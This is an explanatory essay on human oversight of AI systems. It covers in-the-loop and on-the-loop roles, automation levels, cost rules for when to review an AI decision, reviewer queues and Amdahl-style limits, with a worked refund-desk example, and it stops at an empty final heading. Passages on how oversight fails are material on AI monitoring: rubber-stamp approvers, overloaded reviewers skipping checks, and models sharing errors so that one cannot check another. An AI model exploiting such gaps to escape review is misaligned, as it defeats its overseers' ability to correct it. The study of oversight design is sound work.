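# Human-in-the-loop AI and the limits of automation: which tasks can run alone and which must keep to human speed

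## What a human in the loop does, and the decision to be made

An automated system has a "human in the loop" when it cannot complete a piece of work until a person has decided or approved something. For example, a bank's software may score a loan application and then hold it until a loan officer signs. The phrase has an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons, where it bears on whether a use of force is lawful. People now use it wherever organisations hand work to artificial intelligence (AI), from medical imaging to customer service.

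Organisations keep people in the loop because automated systems make mistakes, because some choices depend on what a person knows or wants, and because somebody has to answer for the result. This slows the work. If a program settles a request in two seconds but a person needs three minutes to check it, the work moves at the rate of the checking. Human pacing means holding machine work to the rate at which people can understand, check and stop it. For each task, someone has to decide whether the AI may act alone or whether a person must decide, approve or be able to stop it, despite the delay.

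Definitions of automation differ on how much the machine has to do. Under the US aviation regulator's design standard, *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a device or system must independently carry out a function that a human used to perform. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a textbook chapter on how people interact with automated systems, use a looser definition that also covers functions the machine performs only in part, and functions that a person never performed but conceivably could. The looser definition suits AI better because most of the hard choices concern work that a machine does in part.

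### If the person does nothing

The possible arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the work stops. With a human on the loop, the work continues, because the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, the system completes the task without human input on the individual case, though people may audit the results later.

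Baum and Laux (2026) make this test more exact in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They object that "human in the loop" now covers very different roles, such as an annotator who repeatedly labels examples at a learning system's request and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They define the terms by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop, and has a constitutive role, if no run of the process can produce an effective output without her contribution. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if every default run (one in which nobody outside intervenes) produces an output, but she could intervene to prevent, modify or override it.

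The definitions settle some cases that people might otherwise argue about. Suppose someone looks at each output and lets nearly all of them through. If outputs can't take effect without her sign-off, she is in the loop, however routine the signing has become. If they would go out anyway, she is on the loop, though the two jobs could look identical to an observer. On an ordinary day her watching changes none of the outputs, but it may still be valuable because she would have intervened if one had been defective.

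One person can also hold different roles in different parts of the same work. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. She cannot intervene in the emergency braking, although she may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. The decision about a human in the loop therefore has to be made for each task rather than for the car as a whole, and the same is true of a hospital or an office.

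Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than the definition above. They include a person who reads the logs once a week and corrects the system's future behaviour, and one who sets its limits in advance. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied the first kind of oversight in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months they followed eight tutors of a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on the assistant's answers, which the students had already read. Such work can improve later answers, and it has a place in Baum and Laux's scheme. But the narrower usage is more useful for deciding how to treat an individual task. Under it, a person is on the loop if she can still step in before the output takes effect, and a system whose outputs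 people only audit afterwards is fully automated.

Neither position guarantees that the person does any good. Someone who must approve every case but clicks "approve" without looking is in the loop by definition and checks nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for a kind of corrective role, held by someone with the preparation and the means to intervene, though they allow a person who helps to run the process to hold that role too. One can dispute this definition, since a careful approver who sends back one case in twenty is surely overseeing something. Their concern, which holds however one defines the term, is that a person who helps to run a process makes a poor independent judge of it and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

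### Degrees and stages of automation

Engineers had to decide how to divide work between people and machines long before there was much AI. In 1951, researchers led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air navigation and traffic control, listed judgement and improvisation among the things people do better, and speed and tireless repetition among the things machines do better. Taken literally, the list implies that engineers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

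Hornbæk and colleagues observe that this rule sounds good in theory but is hard to apply in real systems. They describe two other rules. The first is to automate everything that can be automated. This is popular because it promises lower costs, but it leaves people with whatever the designers found too difficult or expensive to automate, and those remaining tasks matter more as the automation grows. The second is to divide the work to maximise economic efficiency, which requires an accurate model of costs and errors that designers rarely have. None of the three rules ensures that a person keeps final control.

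Fitts's list also assigns each function to either the human or the machine. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced this division with a scale of ten levels, which later writers have adapted and cited widely. The table paraphrases the version that Hornbæk and colleagues print, and its last column applies the test of inaction.

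| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
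| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The action goes ahead |

Baum and Laux point to the step between levels 5 and 6, where the person's role changes in kind. At level 5 the system acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Aircraft systems that prevent collisions with the ground show why this difference matters. One design recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilot may ignore. Another takes control if the pilot fails to act, so it can save a pilot who is unconscious, which the first cannot do.

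The step from level 5 to level 6 also matters most for the speed of work. At every level up to 5, the machine waits for a person, who usually takes longer to choose from a full set of options than to approve a single proposal. From level 6 upwards, the work can proceed without a person, although the veto window still adds a delay. The upper levels don't specify whether a person who learns of an action can still undo it. Being told that a payment has gone out is of little help if nobody can recall the money.

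A single number also works poorly when a machine does one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the functions a system can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

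Driving across town with a navigation app involves all four stages. The app gathers information by receiving the car's position and traffic reports, and analyses it by forecasting how long each road will take. The decision stage is choosing a route, which the app automates at level 3 if it shows several routes or level 4 if it proposes one. The driver carries out the action stage by steering and braking. If she buys a car that steers itself, only the fourth stage has to change.

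The app in this example appears to analyse and decide at once, so the line between the two is easy to miss. The driver can check a forecast of 25 minutes when she arrives, but the choice of route also depends on what she cares about, such as tolls, fuel or avoiding motorways. Hornbæk and colleagues argue more generally that any system that makes decisions must rely on assumptions about costs and values, whether or not they are stated. A person may therefore have good reason to leave the forecasting to the machine and keep the choice. This division of labour can also change. Under what the textbook calls adaptive automation, the level of automation shifts with the circumstances, as when a car hands control back to a driver because it cannot manage the road ahead.

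### What the person is there for

There are three different reasons to keep a person in the loop, and it helps to know them before deciding where in the process to put that person. Discussions of oversight often mix them up, but an arrangement that serves one may do nothing for the others.

The most familiar reason to put a human in the loop is to catch errors. Baum and Laux include this purpose when they define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system consciously and is able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They admit that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough". Still, one can count the errors a reviewer finds, estimate the harm they would have done, and weigh that against the expense and delay of the review. This reason may no longer justify having a reviewer if the system improves until it hardly ever errs,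 or if she notices hardly any of its errors.

Improving a system does not so easily remove the need for a person who supplies judgement or intent that the system lacks. A self-driving car may drive flawlessly and still not know where its passenger wants to go. Baum and Laux's other example is a judge who receives a computed score for the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. The judge has to weigh the score alongside legal reasoning and the particulars of the case before deciding on a sentence or parole. The passenger slows the system less than the judge does, because she can state her destination once, whereas the judge has to consider every offender afresh. Deciding whether a task can run alone therefore requires knowing what the person contributes that the system could not obtain otherwise, and whether she can contribute it in advance, as a rule or a limit, or only case by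 case. Many tasks that seem to need a person's approval actually need instructions, which she can give beforehand.

The remaining reason to keep a person in the loop is that somebody should bear responsibility. The problem with this was known by 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* reported that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs in which operators had very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Drawing on earlier research, Faas and colleagues warn that overseers can be held responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence. A sound arrangement gives the person the information, time and authority to bring about a different outcome, which error rates do not measure. Without these, the person's approval gives the injured party someone to blame but protects nobody. For some decisions, the law requires a person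 regardless of error rates.

In practice, one employee often fills all three roles. A clinic that has a doctor sign every computer-written letter may want the doctor to find mistakes, add knowledge of the patient, or put a name on the letter. A quick signature provides the name but probably not the other two, so a clinic that never said which it wanted can't tell whether the signing works.

### The refund desk

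An invented example, where all the numbers are known, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a large online shop's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are large. An AI system reads each request and the order record, works out whether the claim fits the shop's policy, decides, and can pay the refund. It could therefore perform all four of the stages above.

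| | Ordinary requests | Large requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 9,900 | 100 |
| Share the AI gets wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Cost of one error | $40 | $2,000 |
| Time for one review | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost of one review | $2 | $10 |

In a review, a person examines one of the AI's decisions, before or after it takes effect. For both kinds of request, reviewers notice and correct 70% of the wrong decisions they examine, a share called the catch rate. Each reviewer has 400 minutes a day for reviews.

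With nobody checking, the AI makes 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 errors a day on ordinary requests, which cost 198 × $40 = $7,920. It makes 100 × 0.05 = 5 errors a day on large requests, which cost 5 × $2,000 = $10,000. Large requests are 1% of the total but account for more than half of the daily loss of $17,920.

A real shop would know few of these figures at the start. It can learn the error rate only by carefully checking a sample, and the catch rate only by checking the reviewers' work. The figures also cover only how errors are caught. The shop must still decide how generous to be to a loyal customer whose claim arrives a day late, and who is accountable to a customer the desk has wrongly refused.

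The shop's managers can let the AI pay or refuse requests on its own, hold every request until a person approves the decision, or notify a reviewer of each payment and give them a few minutes to stop it. They can also handle large requests differently from ordinary ones.

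## Sort the tasks: criteria for letting a system act alone

The refund desk already sorts its requests by size. Its managers can also split a single request into steps, because reading it, deciding it and paying it carry different risks. The AI can easily look up an order number again if it misreads it, but if it pays the wrong person, the desk may not get the money back.

Most jobs contain many such tasks. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations, or about 18 each, according to Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. A list like this is a reasonable starting point, but its entries are often too broad for deciding what an AI may do alone. A task is worth splitting further as long as its parts would get different answers to the questions below.

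An AI system may be able to do a task that it isn't allowed to do, so the criteria for letting it act alone should cover both ability and permission. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much occupational work AI agents could take over, rates tasks by ability and gives its top rating to those that an agent can finish unaided as well as a competent worker. It separately records whether law, a licence or professional liability requires a human to perform the task or sign for it.

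### Six questions for each task

Managers can put the same questions to every task:

1. How often does the AI get it wrong?
2. What does an error cost, and who bears that cost?
3. Can anyone undo the error, and until when?
4. Can a machine check whether the result is correct?
5. How far is the case from those on which people have tested the system?
6. Can the same error repeat across many cases at once?

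The error rate has to be measured on the task itself. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, grades a system's record on each type of task from "unproven" to "mature". A system that has never done a task starts as unproven, however capable it is in general. This rule is strict, but a model that writes excellent code may still misread a shop's returns policy.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an error that someone can undo does limited harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) classes executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. How long an error stays reversible matters as much as whether it is reversible at all. If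 a shop can recall a payment until midnight but discovers overpayments only when it reconciles its accounts at the end of the month, its payments are irreversible in practice.

If a machine can check a task's output, the task can run at machine speed with some protection against errors. Tomašev and colleagues describe mathematical proofs and formal verification of code as easy to check, and open-ended research as hard. The checker must not make the same mistakes as the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore ranks fixed rules and formal proofs highest, and accepts another trained model as a checker only if measurements show that it is sufficiently independent of the acting model. Many tasks allow only a partial check. At the refund desk, ordinary software can confirm that an order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price, but it can't confirm that a vase arrived broken.

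A system may struggle with a case because the case is unfamiliar or because it is ambiguous, and these problems need different remedies. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish "novelty rejection" from "ambiguity rejection". Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the examples the model learned from, and ambiguity rejection when the model can't find the right answer even for a familiar kind of case, sometimes because its input doesn't determine one.

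A person is more likely to help when a case is new than when evidence is missing. If the shop starts selling furniture and receives its first claim for a scratched table, an experienced clerk can reason from the policy. But if the courier and the customer disagree about whether a parcel arrived, a clerk who sees the same record as the AI can also only guess. Unless she has the time and authority to ask for more evidence, her approval delays the decision without improving it.

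Some unfamiliar cases are constructed to mislead the model, as Hendrickx and colleagues mention, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes exposure to adversaries a separate criterion. A refund desk should expect such cases, since fraudsters will learn which stories the AI accepts. An error rate measured on last year's honest customers is little help in predicting how the AI will handle them.

### When a review is worth its cost

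The answers about error rates and costs feed a simple rule for a single case. Review it when

q·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·M

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, L is the loss from an error, q is the catch rate, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. If the AI is correct, f is the chance that the reviewer changes its decision to a wrong one, and M is the resulting loss.

The rule comes from comparing the expected loss with and without a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. With one, it is c + (1 − q)·p·L + f·(1 − p)·M, which adds what the shop pays for the review, the average loss from errors the reviewer misses, and the average loss from errors she introduces. Review is cheaper when the second total is smaller than the first, and rearranging that condition gives the inequality above.

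At the refund desk, suppose that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, so f is zero, and that the customer's wait costs nothing.

| | Ordinary request | Large request |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a review (q·p·L) | 0.7 × 0.02 × $40 = $0.56 | 0.7 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $70 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $2 | $10 |
| Error rate at which a review breaks even (c ÷ q·L) | about 7% | about 0.7% |

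The shop should therefore review the large requests and let the AI handle the ordinary ones. Reviewing all 100 large requests costs $1,000 a day and saves $7,000. Reviewing all 9,900 ordinary ones would cost $19,800 and save $5,544.

Reviewing ordinary requests wouldn't be worth the cost even if reviewers caught every error, because it would save only $0.80 per request. The shop would need cheaper reviews or a way to pick out the requests most likely to be wrong. For large requests, review is worth the cost as long as reviewers catch more than 10% of the errors.

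That conclusion is more sensitive to f. Suppose that spoiling a correct decision on a large request also costs $2,000. The review was worth $60 after its own cost, and a reviewer who wrongly reverses just over 3% of the AI's correct decisions cancels that gain (0.032 × 0.95 × $2,000 ≈ $60). The shop therefore has to measure whether its reviewers help, and can't assume that f is small.

The idea behind the rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1957), working on character recognition, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. In 1970 he published the best rule for a machine that may refuse to classify an item, an ability now known as the reject option. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should hand an item over when its best answer has at least a probability c of being wrong. With two possible answers,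 it should never hand over if c exceeds 0.5, because guessing carries an average penalty of only 0.5.

Chow's rule would put the threshold for an ordinary refund at $2 ÷ $40, or 5%. The refund desk's threshold is higher, at 7%, because review is worth less when the reviewer catches only 70% of errors instead of all of them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of rejection can differ from case to case.

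Chow assumed that the machine has the true probability of each answer. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that his rule is no longer appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, as they are in practice. This is a problem for any desk that wants to use the AI's own confidence to decide which cases a person should see.

### What an average hides

The rule takes one case at a time and weighs its outcomes by their probabilities. This works well when errors are many, small and unrelated. The AI makes an average of about 198 errors a day on ordinary requests, and if these are unrelated, the daily number will rarely differ from the average by more than about 40.

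But an AI could produce the same average by making no errors for 49 days and then, after a badly worded change to the returns policy, getting all 9,900 requests wrong on the fiftieth. That day would cost the shop 9,900 × $40 = $396,000, or $7,920 a day over the fifty days.

The average saving from a review is still $0.56, so the rule tells the shop to review no ordinary requests, which is now clearly bad advice. Someone who checked twenty requests each morning, for $40, would almost certainly notice the failure on the fiftieth day and could stop the system before it handled the rest. When errors share a cause, finding one is worth far more than correcting it, and the rule ignores that extra value.

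Adding a second AI from another developer may not solve the problem, because the evidence suggests that different models don't fail independently, though some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But it defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, so the high correlations needn't mean that the models share any particular flaw.

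Comparisons that allow for chance agreement are more informative. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for accuracy and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, and the trend may not have continued. Still, a shop with two models that each err 2% of the time shouldn't assume both will be wrong in only 0.04% of cases.

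An average can also hide a small chance of ruin. Suppose one request in 100 million causes a $20 million AI mistake that bankrupts the shop. This raises the expected saving from a review by only $0.14, so reviewing ordinary requests still looks like a waste of money. Yet the desk handles 36.5 million requests in ten years, which gives the shop roughly a 31% chance of going bankrupt, and a bankrupt shop can't recover the loss from its savings in other years.

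Review is a poor defence here, since reviewers who catch 70% of errors would still leave about a 10% chance of bankruptcy. A daily cap on what the AI can pay out would be cheaper and safer. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), which gives software teams criteria for when to use an agent, lists rate limits and reversible actions alongside human approval as ways to constrain harm. Under its criteria, the team should be able to specify these constraints before deployment.

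The rule also depends on whose losses count. When the AI wrongly refuses a $2,000 refund, the customer loses the money and the shop keeps it. If the shop counts only its own loss, say $100 in future business, a review saves 0.7 × 0.05 × $100 = $3.50 and costs $10, so the shop will skip it. If it also counts the customer's loss, the review saves more than $70. The calculation doesn't show which losses the shop should count, but a shop that ignores its customers' losses will review too few cases.

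This gets worse when many organisations rely on the same system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. A customer wrongly flagged as a fraud by one shop's AI can shop elsewhere, but if every shop uses the same AI, she may be flagged everywhere, and the harm won't appear in any single shop's accounts.

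### Why firms stop at partial automation

A firm can also give the AI part of a task and leave the rest to people. Li and colleagues model this choice for computer vision, where the AI might sort scans into normal and abnormal, or narrow down the possible findings, while a radiologist makes the finer distinctions.

Let W be the cost of doing a task with labour alone. If a share δ of the work is visual, and the AI saves a proportion r of the time spent on that share, the total cost becomes (1 − δ·r)·W + κ, where κ is the cost of building and running the AI. A firm should adopt the AI if the saving, δ·r·W, exceeds κ. It must also choose how accurate to make the AI, because greater accuracy raises both r and κ.

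Li and colleagues calculate r from the uncertainty about which category an image belongs to. Workers normally reduce this uncertainty to a certain level, and r is the share of that reduction that the AI achieves. Full automation means that r reaches 1. For example, with two equally likely categories, the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If workers normally reduce it to 0.10 and the AI reduces it to 0.20, then r is 0.49 ÷ 0.59, or about 83%.

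The cost κ rises more and more steeply with accuracy, because each addition of data, training or model size improves the AI by less than the one before. The labour savings don't rise in the same way, so at some point the next improvement costs more than the labour it would save. The firm does best to stop there and let people finish the work.

To estimate these costs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. They applied the results to 420 visual tasks from O*NET and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the occupations about how often workers make mistakes. They used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers checked the estimates.

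One study found that a firm building a system for its own use could profitably automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay, with 8.4% automated partially and 2.4% fully. The rest stayed with people because few firms are large enough to recover the fixed costs. The AI also replaced less labour in more complex tasks. With a small amount of data and training, it replaced 80% of the labour in a task with two categories but only 35% in one with 500.

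Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-term arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this much less when development costs are shared. If a single system serves the whole economy and all its users share those costs, the share worth automating fully rises to 95.8%, and partial automation falls to 3.8%. They describe this as an upper bound, but firms already rent language models by use, so a refund desk's costs are probably closer to the shared case than to those of a firm that builds alone. The results therefore give firms a good reason to stop at partial automation if they have to pay for the last few points of accuracy themselves, but much less reason if a supplier spreads that cost over thousands of customers.

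The model is also less useful for deciding about oversight than for predicting what firms will buy. It includes labour savings as the only benefit and requires only that the AI match workers' usual accuracy, so it has no term for how bad a particular error would be. Airport security screeners rank among the most automatable occupations, with 24% of their working time automatable, largely because their images fall into few categories. This estimate doesn't account for the harm from a missed weapon. Li and colleagues leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work.

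They also assume that the time people spend falls in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes. This may be true for a radiologist choosing from a shorter list, but it isn't true for a reviewer who has to reread the whole refund request to check whether the AI was right.

### Where the criteria conflict

When error rates are still unknown, managers can start by sorting tasks according to whether a machine can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. The table sorts several tasks this way, most of them examples from Tomašev and colleagues.

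| | Someone can undo it in time | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine can check it** | Writing a formal mathematical proof. The AI can work alone, and software discards the proofs that fail. | Executing a trade within fixed limits on price and size. The AI can work alone if software checks the limits first. |
| **A machine can check part of it** | Flagging a suspicious database entry. The AI can work alone, and people look at the flags later. | Deleting a database. Software can check whether any program still uses it, and a person confirms that nobody needs the data. |
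| **Only a person can judge it** | Drafting an email. The AI writes, and a person edits or discards the draft. | Sending an email outside the organisation. A person approves it, unless any mistake would be trivial. |

These are defaults, and the other criteria can override them. The criteria conflict most often over actions that are irreversible but do little harm when they go wrong. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* rules out agents for irreversible actions, regardless of any benefits. IMDA, Singapore's media and digital technology authority, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints such as irreversible actions, and Fintech News Singapore's account of the framework gives payments as an example.

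Irreversibility should count in proportion to how much the shop or its customers could permanently lose. A $40 loss is small even if it is permanent. Following this advice literally would require a person to approve all 9,900 ordinary refunds, which would cost more than three times as much as the errors it prevented. A cap on the size and number of payments serves the purpose better than approving each one.

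Low-stakes tasks are harder to sort when nobody can easily check the results. *HAIF* gives any hard-to-verify task very little autonomy, even when mistakes have small consequences. This is reasonable because people who can't check the results can't learn the error rate, which is the main input to the cost rule. But if q·L is smaller than c, a review costs more than it could save even if the AI were always wrong, so nobody needs to know the error rate. This is probably true of choosing between two harmless wordings of a greeting, but it is not true of an ordinary refund, where q·L is $28 and a review costs $2.

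The hardest tasks are cheap to automate but expensive to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets separate thresholds for automating and checking. A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a worker's wage, but it can verify the result only if an expert can check it within budget and in time. Many tasks may meet the first condition but not the second, and competition will push firms to automate them anyway.

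If errors in such a task would also be serious, *HAIF* restricts the use of AI instead of adding a reviewer, and the cost rule supports this. A reviewer who can't tell a good result from a bad one has a catch rate close to zero, so including her adds her cost but prevents almost none of the loss.

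## Calculate how far human speed limits the whole

The cost rule shows whether reviewing a single case is worthwhile, but not how much all the reviews together slow the work. A firm may buy an AI that works twenty times faster than its staff and find that jobs finish less than twice as fast, because the AI spends most of its time waiting for approval.

The argument that human speed limits joint work has three premises:

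1. Some steps need a person.
2. The rest of the work has to wait for those steps.
3. The person doesn't get faster just because the AI does.

If all three premises are true, the job can't take less time than the person's steps, however fast the AI becomes. But managers can often rearrange a job so that one of them is no longer true.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation they can share, so the part that has to run in sequence soon takes up most of the time.

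To apply the law to people and AI, let a job take 1 unit of time when people do all of it. The serial fraction, h, is the share of that time that only a person can do and that the rest must wait for. The AI does the remaining share, 1 − h. If it works a times faster than a person, it needs (1 − h)/a, so the whole job now takes h + (1 − h)/a. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speedup = 1/(h + (1 − h)/a)

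As the AI gets faster, (1 − h)/a shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/h, but never exceeds it.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of decisions that only a person can make, and an AI does the other nine hours' work 20 times faster. The table shows the result, along with two versions in which the firm also checks the AI's work.

| | Person works | AI works | Job waits | Total | Speedup | Limit, however fast the AI |
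|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1 h | 0.45 h | 0 | 1.45 h | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| One hour of new review | 2 h | 0.45 h | 0 | 2.45 h | 4.1 times | 5 times |
| Eight approvals that each wait 30 minutes | 1 h | 0.45 h | 4 h | 5.45 h | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Without checks, doubling the AI's speed raises the speedup only from 6.9 to 8.2. Giving the AI half of the person's hour of work, at the original speed, raises it to 10.3.

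The last row assumes that each approval takes only a few seconds once the person sees the request. The four hours of waiting therefore take almost no labour, but they slow the job far more than the hour of review does. Firms should record working time and waiting time separately because they are reduced in different ways. Better tools or fewer reviews reduce working time. A firm can reduce waiting time by having someone available to answer, or by asking less often. If one approval could replace the eight, the job would take 1.95 hours, a speedup of 5.1, though the firm would still have to decide where to place that approval.

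The AI saves 8.55 hours on this job, so if reviewing and waiting add more than that, the firm would finish sooner without it.

### How many reviewers the desk needs

Amdahl's law describes one job. The refund desk handles thousands of independent requests, so many people can review them at the same time. The desk's limit is its review capacity, the number of cases its people can examine properly in a day.

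Reviewing every request would take 9,900 × 3 + 100 × 15 = 31,200 minutes a day, which is full-time work for 78 reviewers. Reviewing only the large requests would take 1,500 minutes a day, the work of 3.75 reviewers, so the shop needs at least four.

Requests don't arrive evenly. When several come in together, they form a queue, which reviewers can clear only in time they don't need for new requests. Four reviewers look economical because they would be busy 94% of the time, but they would have only 100 spare minutes a day between them, compared with 500 for five reviewers.

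Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to calculate how long cases wait for a team's attention:

average wait = r/(1 − r) × (1 + v)/2 × t

Here r is the load, the share of the team's capacity that the work uses. v measures how much the time per case varies (its variance divided by the square of its average), and t is the average time the team spends on a case.

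With four reviewers, r/(1 − r) is 0.9375 ÷ 0.0625 = 15. With five, it is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, a fifth as much. The fifth reviewer also reduces t, so cases wait about six times as long with four reviewers as with five. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the formula would give an average wait of 28 minutes with four reviewers and 4.5 minutes with five. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that requests arrive at random and treats the team as one very fast reviewer, a simplification that Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge.

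The fifth reviewer costs about $267 a day at the desk's rates, far less than the $7,000 that reviewing large requests saves. A manager who looks only at how busy the staff are would still be tempted to cut the post.

When the load reaches 100%, the formula has no finite answer, because work arrives at least as fast as the team can do it and the queue keeps growing. A team of 78 reviewers, barely enough to check every request, would have this load. The shop would need 104 reviewers to bring it down to 75%.

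An AI can also lengthen the queue even when it shortens the average task. In an example Bartolucci and Vivo constructed, people need about an hour for each task. With AI, they spend half an hour reviewing a draft, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that they miss, and repairing it later takes over two hours. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with the AI and 33 without it, because an occasional long repair delays all the tasks behind it. The AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours, a rate at which people working without it are close to overload.

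Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate how a reviewer should work to limit both errors and delays. As the queue grows, each minute she spends on one draft delays more of the others, so she should let more drafts through unread. In another of their examples, as risky drafts become more common, the minimum chance of error at which she checks a draft rises from 11% to 33%. Overloaded reviewers may therefore keep up their pace but catch a smaller share of errors, and processing times won't show the decline.

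Some recent proposals limit how much work reaches the reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that have to judge AI output, caps the total time spent on review in each period, for example at 100 hours a week. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed that load, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

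Both proposals deliberately keep the work slow when reviewers are scarce. But firms under the competitive pressure that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes may skip the review instead, so human speed limits the work only if someone insists on it.

### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes the size of the job as fixed. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, considers what happens to human effort as the job grows. Liang treats a job as a sequence of E small decisions and divides the human effort into four parts:

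- **Specification** is telling the AI what the person wants.
- **Verification** is checking what it produced.
- **Correction** is fixing its errors.
- **Decomposition** is breaking the job into pieces that it can handle.

A share ν of the decisions are novel, which means that the AI can't predict what the person wants and she has to tell it. Total human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

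where the three c terms are the effort per decision for verification, correction and decomposition. A job twice as large takes twice the effort. A better AI reduces the numbers in the brackets, but Liang claims that effort stays proportional to the size of the job until all four reach zero. It then drops to a constant, such as the minute it takes to give a single instruction, with nothing in between.

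The model rests on five assumptions:

1. The decisions are roughly independent, so an instruction about one doesn't settle the others.
2. Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share stays constant as the job grows.
3. To verify the output, a person must inspect some fraction of it.
4. The person knows what she wants before the AI starts.
5. The AI doesn't learn during the job.

Liang calls the main result "essentially bookkeeping" because each part of the effort is proportional to E by assumption, so their sum is too. The paper's simulations confirm that the formula follows from the assumptions but can't show that real jobs satisfy them.

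Several of the assumptions are doubtful. One instruction often settles many decisions, as when an editor tells an AI to use British spelling throughout a book. Liang accepts that such instructions could make human effort grow more slowly than the job, which would contradict the claim that effort must be either proportional to the size of the job or constant.

Learning would make a larger difference. The chance that a decision is novel might fall as the AI gains experience, from 1 at the first decision to 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. A job of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 instructions on average, and a job of 10,000 would need only 9.8. Liang thinks such learning is the most likely way for the framework to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way during a task.

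The fourth assumption could fail in the other direction, because people often don't know what they want until they see a draft, and then they have to stay involved throughout.

Liang also calls the model "structurally identical" to Amdahl's law, with ν as the serial fraction. The comparison is misleading, because effort can be proportional to the size of a job without being serial. The effort of reviewing refund requests grows with their number, but a shop with twice as many requests can hire twice as many reviewers and finish in the same time.

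Sharing the work is harder when people have to coordinate. Liang models this as a burden that grows with the number of people and the speed of their AI, since everyone's output has to fit together. In one example with invented parameters, AI reduces the effort per unit of work to a tenth. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the job still takes 55% as long as before. This may describe a team designing a single piece of software, but not the refund desk, where reviewers hardly need to talk to each other.

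### Reliability and the distance between checks

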